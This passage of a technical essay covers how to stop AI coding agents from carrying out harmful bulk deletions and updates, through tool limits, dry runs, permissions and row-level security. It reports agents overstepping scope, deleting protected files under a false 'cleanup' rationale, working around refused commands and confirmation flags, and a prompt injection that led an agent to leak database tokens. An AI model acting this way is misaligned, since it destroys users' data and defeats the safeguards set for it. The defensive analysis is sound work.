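All 76 pairs of prompts ran in Claude Code. One prompt in each pair included a paragraph on what the user had authorized, and the other left it out. Without the paragraph, the rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 of 76 runs) for GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest rise of the three.

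*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of work on securing these agents, takes this result to mean that the agent matches its behavior to a sentence about scope instead of working out the limits from the task. Even if the sentence works, this interpretation weakens the case for judgment, which was that a model can infer what the user didn't think to write down. If the agent behaves well only when someone has spelled out the limits, the protection depends on the user's foresight, and a user who foresaw the limits could have put them in the tool.

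A paragraph stating what is out of bounds may not reduce overstepping much. In the 500 more varied scenarios, GLM-4.6 in Claude Code overstepped in 14.4% of runs with no statement of scope, 12.2% with a hint in an accompanying file, and 11.8% with an explicit statement of what was out of bounds. For MiniMax-M2.7, the rates were 13.2%, 12.2% and 10.1%. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

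In one run with an explicit statement, GLM-4.6 in OpenHands deleted a folder that contained a file marked "do not delete" and another that the company needed for compliance. The agent justified the deletion as cleaning up temporary leftovers.

Qu and colleagues treat the larger set as the better guide to the average effect, and the 76 pairs as an upper bound, because those pairs come from scenarios where the paragraph matters most. Results from the pairs also varied with the scenarios generated. With a different set, MiniMax-M2.7 without the paragraph overstepped in 6.6% of runs instead of 21.1%.

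Stating the scope is still worthwhile because it takes only a sentence. For the customer table, the user could write: "Delete only accounts whose type is 'test'. There should be about 300. If you find many more, stop and show me." This gives the agent a definition that excludes Ms Testa and a number to compare with its own count. The instruction makes a mistake less likely, but one call could still delete 50,000 records.

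Newer models may follow such instructions better. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints, although it is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it can't verify. OpenAI's fall from 48% to 0% suggests that models can also improve at staying within their task. The models in the Overeager study are at least a generation old, so its rates don't necessarily apply to late 2026. Rerunning the 500 scenarios on current models would show how much the rates have changed and whether the gap between products has closed.

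### A low error rate on a large operation

Critics of this view accept that models make few mistakes, and object that one mistake with a bulk tool can be enormous. The expected loss from a call is

*p* × *n*

where *p* is the chance that the call is wrong and *n* is the number of records it then damages.

Suppose an agent deletes the 312 test accounts one at a time and picks a real customer by mistake 1% of the time. It will delete about three real customers. Suppose a second agent does the whole job in one call, and once in 1,000 times it sends an empty filter, which deletes all 50,000 accounts in the table. Its expected loss is 0.001 × 50,000, or about 50 customers, which is 16 times the first agent's loss even though it makes a tenth as many mistakes per call.

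The result depends on how bad the rare mistake is. If the second agent's mistake is to use the loose filter for "test", which catches 828 real customers, the expected loss is only 0.8 customers per cleanup, and the bulk call is the safer choice. The average also doesn't show how the losses are spread over time. A company would notice an agent that deletes three customers in every cleanup and could fix it, but it would get no such warning of a mistake that follows 999 perfect cleanups, when people will have stopped checking.

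Even a low accident rate also matters at scale. If one in 10,000 bulk deletion calls goes wrong, a company that makes 5,000 of them a year will have an accident every two years on average, and 1,000 such companies will have about 500 accidents a year in total.

People who expect models to improve can reasonably reply that a better model lowers *p* for every tool it uses, including the thousands that nobody will get around to fixing. It should also lower *n*, because an agent that counts its matches first will notice if there are 50,000 instead of 312. The alternative to an agent is often a tired person with the same tool. The Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume apparently did it without an agent. Limits also delay legitimate work, which the formula leaves out.

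But improvement hasn't been steady. Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 as slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior. Claude Sonnet 5 has replaced Sonnet 4.6, which the Overeager study tested, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model rates its alignment risk as "very low" but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with the company in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk from misalignment is still low. That rating is about catastrophic harm, though, and a model could deserve it and still occasionally delete the wrong customer records.

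People also trust better models with more. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes how Claude Mythos Preview could be Anthropic's best-aligned model at the time and still pose the greatest alignment risk, partly because a more capable model can do more harm and people have less incentive to supervise it. If the probability of a harmful error, *p*, falls to a tenth of its previous value and the company then gives the agent tables ten times as large, the expected loss stays the same.

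It is also hard to show that *p* is low enough. If a model makes no mistakes in *m* independent test runs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*m*, at 95% confidence. After 500 runs without a mistake, the rate could therefore be as high as 0.6%, which would mean an expected loss of 300 customers per call with an empty filter. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 runs without a mistake, on tasks much like the ones the company will give the agent.

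## The case for limits inside the tool: counts, dry runs and maximums

A tool that empties a table because one argument is missing is badly designed, no matter who calls it. People who hold this view think agents are running into old software faults, and that the remedy is to build limits into the tools. These limits apply to every model, script and employee that uses the tools, and compaction can't remove them as it can remove an instruction from a conversation.

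A limit is also easier to test than a model's judgment, which takes tens of thousands of runs without an error to verify. A developer needs only a handful of tests to show that a tool refuses to delete 501 records when its maximum is 500.

Madden (2026) writes in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the recent losses "aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures". Madden leads the engineering of Prisma's open-source library, and some of the evidence comes from Prisma itself. The library's `prisma migrate reset` command wipes a database, and older versions suggested running it whenever the database got into a state they couldn't handle. Other commands stop with a warning, but the warning includes the flag that overrides it, such as `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to make the command succeed will often add the flag. According to Madden, an agent asked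 to change one field deleted 87 tables this way.

Prisma 8 has no reset command and no shadow database, the scratch copy that the agent in the July Supabase case confused with production. When an update would destroy data, the command stops and lists the destructive operations. A `-y` flag accepts only the operations on that list, whereas the old flag accepted whatever the command turned out to destroy. Madden is promoting Prisma 8, but the admissions about earlier versions are unflattering to the company.

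### A two-step bulk delete

The same idea, applied to deleting many records, leads to a tool with two calls. The preview call finds the records and changes nothing. The execute call accepts a plan from an earlier preview but doesn't accept a filter.

```
preview_delete(filter):
    if filter is empty: refuse
    ids = identifiers of every record that matches filter
    if count(ids) > MAXIMUM:
        refuse, and return count(ids) and a random sample
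    plan = save(filter, ids, fingerprint(ids),
                expiry = now + 5 minutes)
    return plan.id, count(ids), a random sample,
           plan.fingerprint, plan.expiry

execute_delete(plan_id):
    plan = load(plan_id)
    if plan is missing, expired or already used: refuse
    now_ids = identifiers that match plan.filter now
    if fingerprint(now_ids) != plan.fingerprint: refuse
    if count(plan.ids) > BUDGET_LEFT: refuse
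    mark plan as used; subtract count(plan.ids) from BUDGET_LEFT
    delete a small random batch of plan.ids, then check
    delete the rest in larger batches, checking after each
```

The company sets `MAXIMUM` and the budget in the tool's configuration. If they were arguments, the agent could raise them.

The preview returns a preflight count, a sample of the matching records, a fingerprint, an expiry time and a plan identifier. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the sorted record identifiers, and it changes if even one identifier is different. The tool uses it to check that the filter still selects the same records, and anyone reading the log later can use it to confirm that the plan that ran was the one in the preview. It doesn't reveal changes to the records' contents, because it covers only the identifiers. The expiry time stops a forgotten plan from running long afterwards.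 The agent sends back the plan identifier to execute the plan.

Many existing tools instead have a single call with a dry-run option, which reports what would change without changing anything. The agent writes the filter twice, once for the dry run and once for the real call, and the two can differ. For example, an agent could preview accounts whose type is "test" and then delete every account containing the word "test". A plan identifier avoids this mismatch because the agent doesn't have to write the filter again.

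### Why each rule is there

The dry run should be the default because agents leave arguments out, and a missing argument then produces a report instead of destroying data. A smaller danger is that the agent may mistake the report for a completed deletion. The tool on Glama's *memory_bulk_delete* page, which clears an agent's stored memories, defaults to a dry run but doesn't mention this in its description. An agent could use it and wrongly tell the user that the memories are gone. Separate names for previewing and executing make this mistake less likely, and the preview's result can also state that nothing has changed.

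Rejecting empty filters is the easiest rule to add, and several projects already have a version of it. *Soteria* (2026), a system that checks an agent's calls against formal rules, requires every `DELETE` query to contain a `WHERE` clause, which holds the filter. Prisma 8 can do the same. But the rule in *Soteria* checks only that the word `WHERE` is present, so `WHERE 1 = 1`, which is true of every row, would satisfy it. Counting the matching rows catches this case, because a filter that matches all 50,000 customers exceeds the maximum however the agent wrote it.

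Kaya and colleagues tested a guard of this kind, which looks for dangerous patterns in the text of a statement, on scripted mistakes. It stopped half of the mass deletions and all of the mass updates, but none of the cleanups meant for staging that ran in production, because those statements look ordinary. Even the good results overstate how well the guard works, because the researchers wrote the guard and the mistakes in the same week.

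When a selection exceeds the maximum, the tool should refuse the whole call. If it silently deleted the first 500 of the 1,140 matches instead, about 363 of those would be real customers, assuming the matches came in no particular order. The agent would see a successful deletion, notice that some "test" accounts were left, and call again, deleting all 1,140 in three calls.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) shows the same problem with refunds. In its test, an operator asks for a $1,200 refund through a support role limited to $500 per call. The researchers count a refusal as a success and an unrequested refund of $500 as a failure, because the customer never agreed to the smaller amount. With a direct tool that had no limit, a refund went through in 54 of 60 runs. Where the platform enforced the limit, no refund above $500 went through, but nine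 smaller ones did. An agent that can't do what the user asked may do part of it, so the refusal message needs to include an instruction to stop and report back.

A session budget is needed because an agent can repeat a call that stays under the maximum. It should count records. PolicyLayer's *bulk_modify* page suggests a limit of 30 calls a minute for a mail tool that changes every message matching a query. That slows down a loop, but the first call can still change the whole mailbox. If *B* is a budget in records, the session's reach falls from min(*N*, *k* × *b*) to

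min(*N*, *k* × *b*, *B*)

A maximum of 100 records per call and a budget of 500 records per session would stop the loop of 500 calls that would have emptied the customer table after its fifth call. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, also proposes separate budgets for tool calls, text, time and the risk of a harmful write, with the agent stopping when any one runs out.

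For a budget to work, the tool has to subtract the number of records from it before deleting them, or two simultaneous calls can both use the same allowance. The budget should also apply to each account over a set period, such as a day. PolicyLayer tracks its limits per agent session and resets them automatically, so an agent that opens a new session may get a new allowance.

The last rule is to start with a small batch, which engineers call a canary. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) lists it among the controls a write tool needs, along with checks on the result and a way to roll back. The tool might delete ten accounts, check the result, delete 50 more, check again, and then delete the rest.

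The check has to use information that isn't in the filter. If the tool checks only that ten accounts containing "test" are gone, the loose filter passes. A better check is whether any of the ten had paid an invoice in the past year, and whether the number of orders has stayed the same. The order count matters because many databases delete a customer's orders along with the customer, and a preview that counts only customers won't show those deletions.

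Some jobs shouldn't be split into batches. If a company is converting its prices from one currency to another and stops after the first 60, its catalogue will contain two currencies. For a job like this, the tool can make all the changes inside one database transaction, check them, and then either commit or cancel the whole set. Emails and calls to outside services can't go in a transaction.

### The maximum and the customer table

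The company that wants to remove its 312 test accounts sets the maximum at 500. The agent could make four selections:

| Selection | Records matched | Real customers among them | Result with a maximum of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account type is "test" | 312 | 0 | Allowed |
| Record contains "test" | 1,140 | 828 | Refused |
| Contains "test" and no login this year | 312 | 212 | Allowed |
| No filter | 50,000 | 49,688 | Refused |

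The loose filter fails, and the agent gets back the count of 1,140 and a sample. It then has to narrow the filter and may do so badly. In the third row, it has added a condition about logins, reasonably assuming that nobody uses test accounts. The filter now matches 100 test accounts and 212 customers who haven't logged in lately. The total of 312 happens to be exactly the number the company expected, so the tool allows the call.

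A maximum limits the damage from a call but doesn't check whether the call selected the right records. It still greatly reduces the expected loss, which was 50 customers per call for the agent that sends an empty filter once in 1,000 calls. With a maximum of 500 records, the tool refuses any call that selects more, so a mistaken call can lose at most 500 customers. At the same error rate, the expected loss is at most half a customer per call.

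The sample is a better guide to correctness. If a share *w* of the selected records is wrong, a random sample of *s* records contains no wrong ones with a probability of about

(1 − *w*)<sup>*s*</sup>

In the third row *w* is 68%, and a sample of 20 will almost certainly include a real customer. If a tenth of the selection is wrong, a sample of 20 includes none of the wrong customers about 12% of the time. If only three of the 312 customers are wrong, the sample includes at least one of them 18% of the time. A sample is therefore likely to reveal a bad filter but can easily miss a few exceptions.

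The sample also has to be random, because the first 20 records in the table may all be test accounts that the developers created in the company's first week. The person or model checking the sample then has to recognize that Ms Testa's account isn't a test account.

A count of 1 is no use for a container such as the PocketOS volume, so the preview has to cover what the container holds. It could report that the volume was attached to a production database and how much data was on it. Prisma leaves such commands out, which is simpler when agents rarely need them.

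### Updates and new records

For an update, the preview should show which fields will change, with old and new values for the sample. In the example of the 10% rise for Turkish customers, a row whose country is Germany would reveal the wrong condition, and a total going from 200 to 2,200 would reveal an arithmetic mistake. The tool can also report the largest change in the selection, since a random sample may miss one absurd value among thousands of normal ones. A list of permitted fields stops an agent that is correcting addresses from also changing account balances.

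The plan should store the new values, such as "220", instead of instructions such as "add 10%". The fingerprint should cover the old and new values as well as the identifiers, because an update can select the right rows but write the wrong values to them. The saved old values also help to undo the change.

A create call usually has no existing selection to count, so the limits apply to what the call will produce. For an import, that means a maximum number of new rows and a count of how many look like duplicates of existing ones. For email, it means a maximum number of recipients, and the tool has to expand mailing lists before counting because a single address such as "all-customers" can reach 50,000 people.

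New records can trigger other actions. If the company's software sends a welcome message to each new customer, importing 5,000 customers also sends 5,000 messages, and the preview should include that number. The tool might send the first batch to ten recipients, then pause long enough for complaints and returned messages to arrive. Idempotency keys, which let a service recognize a repeated write, address the separate problem of the same import arriving twice.

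### Older versions of these limits

Database and infrastructure software had most of these controls before agents used it. The MySQL database has an option called `--safe-updates`, also called `--i-am-a-dummy`, that rejects an `UPDATE` or `DELETE` unless the statement selects rows by a key (an indexed column) or includes a `LIMIT`, which caps the number of rows. It would normally reject the loose filter, because MySQL can't use an ordinary index to find "test" in the middle of a word.

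But an agent could get the same statement accepted by adding `LIMIT 50000`, and a `LIMIT` of 500 would silently restrict it to the first 500 matches. The option also cuts off read results at 1,000 rows unless the query sets its own limit. This was convenient for a person at a terminal, but it gives an agent the kind of partial list that can lead to a mass deletion.

MySQL's manual recommends the option for beginners, who have to turn it on. MariaDB, a closely related database, has the same setting, and its *sql_safe_updates* page lists it as off by default. Because the setting can be changed during a session, an agent that writes its own SQL may be able to switch it off again.

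Terraform, the infrastructure tool in the DataTalks.Club case, comes closest to the two-step delete. *terraform plan command*, documentation from Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, explains that a user can save a plan to a file and execute it later. HashiCorp says that Terraform then performs only the changes listed in the plan. It accepts no further planning options at that stage, and HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that it doesn't ask for confirmation either, because it treats passing the file as approval. Terraform also rejects a saved plan if Terraform's record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made. Each version of the record has a serial number, and the number in the plan must match the latest one, according to a reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*.

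A saved plan for Grigorev's `terraform destroy` would have listed the course platform's database. The plan would have helped only if he or the agent had read it before applying it, because Terraform can't determine which database matters.

HashiCorp also warns that plan files contain sensitive values in readable form. A bulk tool that saves 312 full customer records in every plan has the same problem. A deletion plan needs only the record identifiers. For an update, the tool can encrypt the old values and delete them once nobody needs them.

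Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines, offers a dry run on the server. The server puts the request through every normal stage except the last, which is storing the result. According to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019), the server fills in default values, validates the object and passes it through the usual plug-ins, which can reject or modify it. The server then returns the object it would have saved.

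A dry run that uses the same code as the real operation is more reliable than a separate estimate. A tool that counts records with one piece of code and deletes them with another can report 312 and delete 1,140, for example if only the counting code ignores archived records. The Kubernetes dry run also needs the same permissions as the real request, so it shows whether that request would be allowed.

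Some of the plug-ins have effects outside the server, and a dry run could trigger those by accident. Under *KEP-576*, the Kubernetes design document, the server rejects a dry run if it would reach an outside plug-in that doesn't support one. A bulk tool could do the same, reporting that no preview is available when it can't preview an action without performing part of it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, some values, such as random identifiers and timestamps, will probably differ between the dry run and the real request.

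### What current MCP servers do

Few of these controls have reached the tools that agents use. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry and estimated that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step in the server. A further 8.9% have one that the agent can complete by itself, for example by setting `confirm=true` or returning a token it got from a preview. The study measured only one of these controls, confirmation, so it doesn't show how many tools have a maximum.

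A confirmation flag provides very little protection. In 160 runs where the user had asked for a deletion, one model set `confirm=true` in its first call 135 times, before the server had requested it. The model was doing what the user wanted, but it had skipped the preview. A tool for the business software ServiceNow, described on Glama's *Query Delete Records* page, has the same weakness. By default it only counts the matching records, but a call with `confirm=true` deletes them all. The description includes an instruction to run the count first, but an agent can skip that step and still set the flag.

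An agent can't skip the preview in the two-step design, because it can't make up a valid plan identifier. Yao and colleagues would still class that design with the flags, since the agent can return the identifier without asking anyone, and they are right that this isn't human approval. The design does guarantee that the count and the sample are in the conversation before the operation runs, and that the maximum applies even if the agent ignores both.

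The security company Zscaler has one of the more complete versions. According to its *Write Operations* page, all writes are off by default. An administrator must turn them on and list the permitted tools by name or pattern, and no setting enables everything. A delete call returns a message and a signed token that works once, expires after 300 seconds, and is valid only for that tool and target. The agent is supposed to show the message to a person before calling again with the token. The signature stops an attacker from forging a token, but the server gives the agent a genuine one, so the server can't verify that the agent asked anyone.

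The server for Tally, an online form builder, uses a confirmation phrase to try to close that gap. The call needs a token from the preview and the exact words "DELETE ALL" from a human, according to Glama's *confirm_bulk_delete* page. The agent must also show the forms to a person first, according to both that page and Glama's *preview bulk delete* page. But the phrase is an ordinary argument that the agent fills in. The older version of the tool, on Glama's *bulk_delete_forms* page, deletes forms in batches of 10 by default and 50 at most, which at least makes a deletion easier to interrupt.

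Mail servers vary a lot in their safeguards. One for Proton Mail, on Glama's *bulk_delete* page, accepts either a list of messages or a search, and has an optional dry run that returns the exact identifiers it would delete. It moves messages to the trash unless the agent asks for permanent deletion and sets a confirmation flag. It recommends lists over searches for destructive cleanups, partly because Proton's index of message text runs 30 to 60 seconds behind, so a search can miss recent mail. Another Proton Mail server, which Glama lists under the same tool name, has a configurable maximum batch size, but it requires confirmation for permanent deletion only if the owner has turned that on.

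A server for Fastmail puts its limits on the wrong tool. Its test tool, described on Glama's *test_bulk_operations* page, marks messages as read or unread, defaults to a dry run and handles at most ten messages. Its `bulk_delete` tool has no dry run and accepts a list of any length. It moves the messages to the trash, however, so a mistake is probably recoverable.

MongoDB's `delete-many` doesn't count the matching documents before deleting them, and it has no maximum. Its confirmation message shows the filter, so the person reading it has to guess how many documents match. In the code that Glama reproduces, the tool can already get the database's plan for a deletion before running it, but it uses the plan only to check whether the query uses an index. Adding a count at that step looks like a small change.

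A hard cap is easiest to add when the selector is a list. PolicyLayer describes an Airtable tool that deletes at most 10 records per call. Any software between the agent and the tool can enforce that limit by counting the identifiers. It can't do this when the selector is a filter, because the number of matching records has to come from the database. This is a good reason to put the limit in the tool itself, even if a company also runs a proxy that checks calls.

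### Friction

Previews slow an agent down, but they may help it complete more tasks. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) tested the same model on 50 office tasks, once with ordinary tools and once with tools that can search, preview, execute and verify. With the second set, the average response time rose from 3.1 to 4.6 seconds and the amount of text processed rose from 1,840 to 2,520 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). The number of tasks completed rose from 32 to 44, and the number that needed human help fell from 11 to 3.

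Most of that can't be attributed to the preview. The new tools also accept descriptions such as "downtown branch" and look up the identifier, and the number of tasks with a made-up or wrong identifier fell from 14 to 2. Only 25 of the 85 tools in the company's system support a preview. The token figures are also unreliable, because another part of the paper lists the same difference of 680 tokens as a saving. The experiment does suggest that a multi-step tool needn't increase the total number of calls. The average fell from 4.8 to 3.2 per task because the agent made fewer failed attempts.

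For a bulk deletion, a few extra seconds hardly matter next to the days it took to restore the data at PocketOS. The extra step is harder to justify for small changes that are easy to undo, such as marking three messages as read. A company can reserve the two-step version for calls above a certain size. Pan and Hou's system similarly raises a call's risk level when it affects more than 10 records or can't be undone.

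The agent can read the preview itself, compare the count with the request, and continue without interrupting a person. This gives less protection than human review, but it avoids a stream of prompts that people learn to click through.

### Large jobs

Some large deletions are legitimate. Salesforce's *SObject Deletes* page, which describes an MCP server for deleting business records, lists removing duplicates, archiving, and purging records created by mistake as uses. A company that has to erase 4,000 customer records can't do so with a maximum of 500 and a matching daily budget, but it doesn't have to raise the maximum permanently.

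Someone with the authority to do so can raise the limit for one job, for example by allowing 4,000 deletions from one table on one day. The usual maximum still applies to everything else, and the job still goes through a preview and a small first batch. If the same job comes up every week, an engineer can write and test a script for it, and the agent then needs permission only to start the script.

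An expected count is more flexible than a fixed maximum. The user states roughly how many records there should be, and the tool refuses if the preflight count differs by more than, say, 10%. With "about 300", the tool accepts 312 and refuses 1,140. With "4,000", it accepts the erasure job and would refuse an empty filter. The expected count has to come from a source other than the filter, such as the list of erasure requests. If an agent runs the preview, gets 1,140 and enters that as the expected count, the check can't catch a wrong filter. The tool should also keep the fixed maximum, because users sometimes guess wrong and agents sometimes enter a guess of their own.

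Choosing the ordinary maximum takes some knowledge of the work. If nearly all of a company's cleanups in the past year involved fewer than 200 records, a limit of 500 will rarely block routine work. A limit of 50 would block it every week, and the staff would soon turn the limit off.

### Ways around the tool

The more serious weakness is that an agent may have another way to reach the same data. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds the database's credentials from opening its own connection and running any command. Prisma can make the safe route easier and detect some changes afterwards, but by then the data may be gone.

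Agents sometimes switch commands when one fails. In a task about freeing disk space, Kaya and colleagues gave agents an identity that couldn't use `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table, or `DROP TABLE`, which removes it. After a refusal, agents deleted rows from the same table with `DELETE` in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. An agent that can run raw SQL could get around a carefully designed `preview_delete` just as easily, so a limit inside the tool holds only when the agent's permissions give it no other access to the table.

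## The case for permissions that rule dangerous calls out, for reads as well as writes

Many database administrators and reliability engineers consider an agent's credential the limit that matters most, because an agent can't misuse a power it lacks. The database checks the credential on every statement, whether the statement comes from a carefully designed tool, raw SQL or a script the agent just wrote, so the agent can't avoid the limit by bypassing the tool.

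Ozar (2025) takes this view of Microsoft's MCP server for its SQL Server database in *Microsoft Introduced AI Integrations for SQL Server*. Ozar argues that the MCP server needs a login like any other application, and that administrators who let that login drop tables have only themselves to blame. In Voice of the DBA's *Limit the Blast Radius*, a response to the PocketOS deletion, Steve Jones writes that companies separate people's roles to limit the damage from inevitable mistakes. Jones thinks agents need the same treatment because they make decisions faster.

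The comparison with other applications slightly understates the risk. An ordinary application can go years without using an excessive permission on its login, but an agent composes new statements all day, and one of them may use it.

### What the credential should leave out

The usual starting point is an identity that can only read. SQL Server's built-in `db_datareader` role can read every table, while `db_datawriter` can insert, update and delete in every table. As a bare minimum, Ozar recommends using such roles and not letting a production login create or drop tables. That does little against a bad bulk call, because a login with `db_datawriter` can still delete every row in every table. Ozar prefers to grant access only to particular tables, or only through views and stored procedures (saved queries and programs inside the database).

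A tool's name is a poor guide to whether it only reads. The database company Aerospike has a read-only profile for agents that leaves out two tools for running "info" commands. Someone sorting the tools by name would probably have included them, because "info" sounds harmless. Aerospike's *MCP tool reference* explains that they are left out because the same channel also accepts requests to truncate data and change the cluster's settings.

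Staging and production need separate credentials. Kaya and colleagues scripted a staging cleanup that ran against production by mistake, and the permissions that database vendors recommend didn't stop it, because one identity could write to both. With a separate identity for each, the same mistake produces an access error. This works only if the agent can't read the production credential. An agent on a developer's laptop can often read all the developer's files, and the PocketOS agent found the over-scoped Railway token in one of them.

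Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) goes further and advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data, but to use a development database or an anonymized copy instead. It acknowledges that many people who build apps with AI have no separate environments and develop on the production database.

Operations that empty a whole collection often have their own permission, which an administrator can withhold. In PostgreSQL, `TRUNCATE` empties a table and needs a different privilege from `DELETE`, although according to the manual it has the same effect as a `DELETE` with no filter. Fernandes (2026) raised this on a PostgreSQL mailing list in *Why does TRUNCATE require a special privilege?* One reply pointed out that an administrator can link tables so that deleting a customer who has orders fails, but `TRUNCATE` with its `CASCADE` option empties both tables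 anyway. Tom Lane, who works on PostgreSQL, found that at first only a table's owner could truncate it. The developers added a separate permission years later so that owners could share the ability without changing what existing `DELETE` grants allowed. The separate permission evidently wasn't meant to limit how many rows someone can remove.

Databases also differ in which permissions let a user empty or drop a whole table or collection, as Kaya and colleagues found when they set up minimal roles. In MySQL, truncating a table requires the right to drop it. MongoDB's built-in `readWrite` role allows dropping a collection, so the researchers had to write a narrower one. In Cassandra, the ordinary right to modify data includes truncation.

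Tokens can be narrow in the same way, covering one action on one resource for a short time. For one type of storage bucket, AWS's *DeleteObjects* recommends a session token that applies to a single bucket and expires. Expiry stops forgotten tokens from working. If the PocketOS token had expired once the work on web domains was finished, it would have been useless to the agent that found it. Expiry does not prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds, however, and AWS's own libraries renew the token automatically while the agent works.

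Many scopes are still broad. Google Cloud's server for Memorystore, a hosted version of Valkey, has a single scope that covers creating, listing, backing up, updating and deleting whole instances. Google Cloud recommends a separate identity for agents that use the server, and any narrower limits have to come from that identity's other permissions.

Backups should be kept under an identity the agent doesn't hold. Kaya and colleagues observe that SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS all recovered their data from a layer the agent couldn't reach. A company can set up this separation in Amazon's file storage, S3. In a bucket that keeps old versions, an ordinary deletion only adds a marker that hides the file. Destroying a version requires a separate permission, `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`, and the owner can also require a one-time code from a physical device or an app. An agent with only the ordinary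 delete permission can hide every file in the bucket but can't destroy any.

### Tiers and lists

AWS's Valkey server for agents sorts commands into three tiers by risk. According to AWS's *How Valkey MCP Server works*, `valkey_read` handles commands such as `GET` and `SCAN`, `valkey_write` handles changes such as `SET` and `DEL`, and `valkey_admin` handles configuration and high-impact operations. AWS's *Guardrails and tracking usage* adds that the read tier is always available and that the write tier blocks commands such as `FLUSHALL`, which empties every database on the server. The admin tier is off unless a server setting enables it, and each call to it needs explicit confirmation. For exploring production data, an operator can start the server with `--readonly`.

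The write tier includes `DEL`, which accepts a list of keys. An agent that lists every key with `SCAN` and passes them all to `DEL` gets the same result as `FLUSHALL` in a few more steps, because the tiers limit the kind of operation but not the number of keys.

Redis Field Engineering has a server for Redis, the database from which Valkey descends, that also uses three tiers but divides them differently:

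| Operation | AWS's Valkey server | Redis Field Engineering's server |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Always on | On by default |
| Create or update | Write tier | Read-write tier |
| Delete | Write tier | Full tier |
| Flush everything | Admin tier | Full tier |

AWS's division allows an agent to remove one expired key without being able to flush the server, but on the Redis server, any agent that has to delete something needs the tier that includes flushing. The Redis server's middle tier also treats updates as non-destructive, although overwriting 50,000 values can do as much harm as deleting them.

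Zscaler's server allows finer distinctions, because an administrator must list the permitted write tools. The pattern `zia_update_*_rule` permits changes to existing rules but no new rules and no deletions. The server doesn't register tools outside the list, so the agent can't call them. For an unattended pipeline, Zscaler recommends listing the create and update tools it needs and no delete tools. The company calls a narrow list the strongest control where the agent's software can't prompt a person.

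One Zscaler product also holds every change as pending until someone calls an activation tool, which must be on the list too. An administrator could therefore let an agent prepare 200 rule changes and leave activation to a person.

A list of permitted tools can still allow too much if its patterns are broad. For example, `zpa_*` permits every write tool in another Zscaler product, presumably including any added in later versions. An agent with permission to update rules can also update every rule.

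### One row or all of them

The company with 312 test accounts needs an agent that can delete customer records, so it can't withhold that permission. In PostgreSQL, `GRANT DELETE ON customers` lets a role delete one row or all 50,000, and the command has no option to cap the number of rows. In S3, `s3:DeleteObject` likewise allows a request to delete one object or 1,000.

Dataverse, Microsoft's database for business records, is a partial exception. A bulk deletion job there needs the `BulkDelete` privilege as well as the ordinary `Delete`. An agent with only `Delete` has to delete records in a loop, which someone can stop.

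Row-level security comes closer to a real limit. An administrator writes a policy, which is a condition that the database tests on each row, normally before it applies the user's own filter. Using the commands in PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the company could set up its cleanup agent like this:

```
GRANT SELECT (id, type, last_login) ON customers TO cleanup_agent;
GRANT DELETE ON customers TO cleanup_agent;
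ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY see_all ON customers
    FOR SELECT TO cleanup_agent USING (true);
CREATE POLICY only_tests ON customers
    FOR DELETE TO cleanup_agent USING (type = 'test');
```

A call with no filter now deletes the 312 test accounts and leaves the other 49,688 customers alone. The loose filter for "test" fails with an error, because it has to read names and notes, and the role can read only three columns. In the formula for a session's reach, the policy replaces the size of the table, *N*, with the number of rows the agent may change, *N<sub>p</sub>*:

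min(*N<sub>p</sub>*, *k* × *b*, *B*)

Here *N<sub>p</sub>* is 312. The policy works so well because a column already separates the rows the agent may delete from the rest. Many jobs have no such column. If the agent has to remove duplicate customers, for example, any customer could be a duplicate, so the policy must allow it to delete any of the 50,000, and the formula gives the same answer as before.

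The policies don't apply to `TRUNCATE`, and superusers and the table's owner normally bypass them. The agent must also not be able to change the `type` column, or it could relabel a customer account as a test account and then delete it. PostgreSQL skips forbidden rows without reporting them, so an agent that passes a list of 1,140 identifiers gets back only a count of 312 deletions. It may then look for another way to delete the other 828.

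Permissions can limit how many rows an agent deletes only by making it use code that counts them. An administrator can put the two-step delete into stored procedures, let the agent's role run them, and withhold `DELETE` permission on the table. PostgreSQL can run such procedures with their owner's rights instead of the caller's, so they can delete rows that the agent can't delete directly. The maximum of 500 then applies even to an agent that writes its own SQL.

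### Why bulk reads need limits

Some designers leave reads open. AWS describes its read tier as the lowest-risk level of access, and the Redis and Zscaler servers also start with reads on and writes off. This is partly reasonable, because a read changes nothing, an agent can safely repeat it, and every preflight count and sample depends on it. An agent is also more dangerous if it can't look at data before deleting it.

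But nobody can undo a disclosure. Although the company can restore 828 deleted customer records from a backup, it can't make an outside contractor forget those customers' details.

Injected text can also turn a broad read into a leak. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes how researchers at General Analysis demonstrated this with Supabase's MCP server. A developer asks a coding agent to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains an attacker's instructions. The agent follows them, reads a table of private access tokens, and copies its contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them. The agent connects with a role that bypasses row-level security, so the database's policies don't restrict what it can read.

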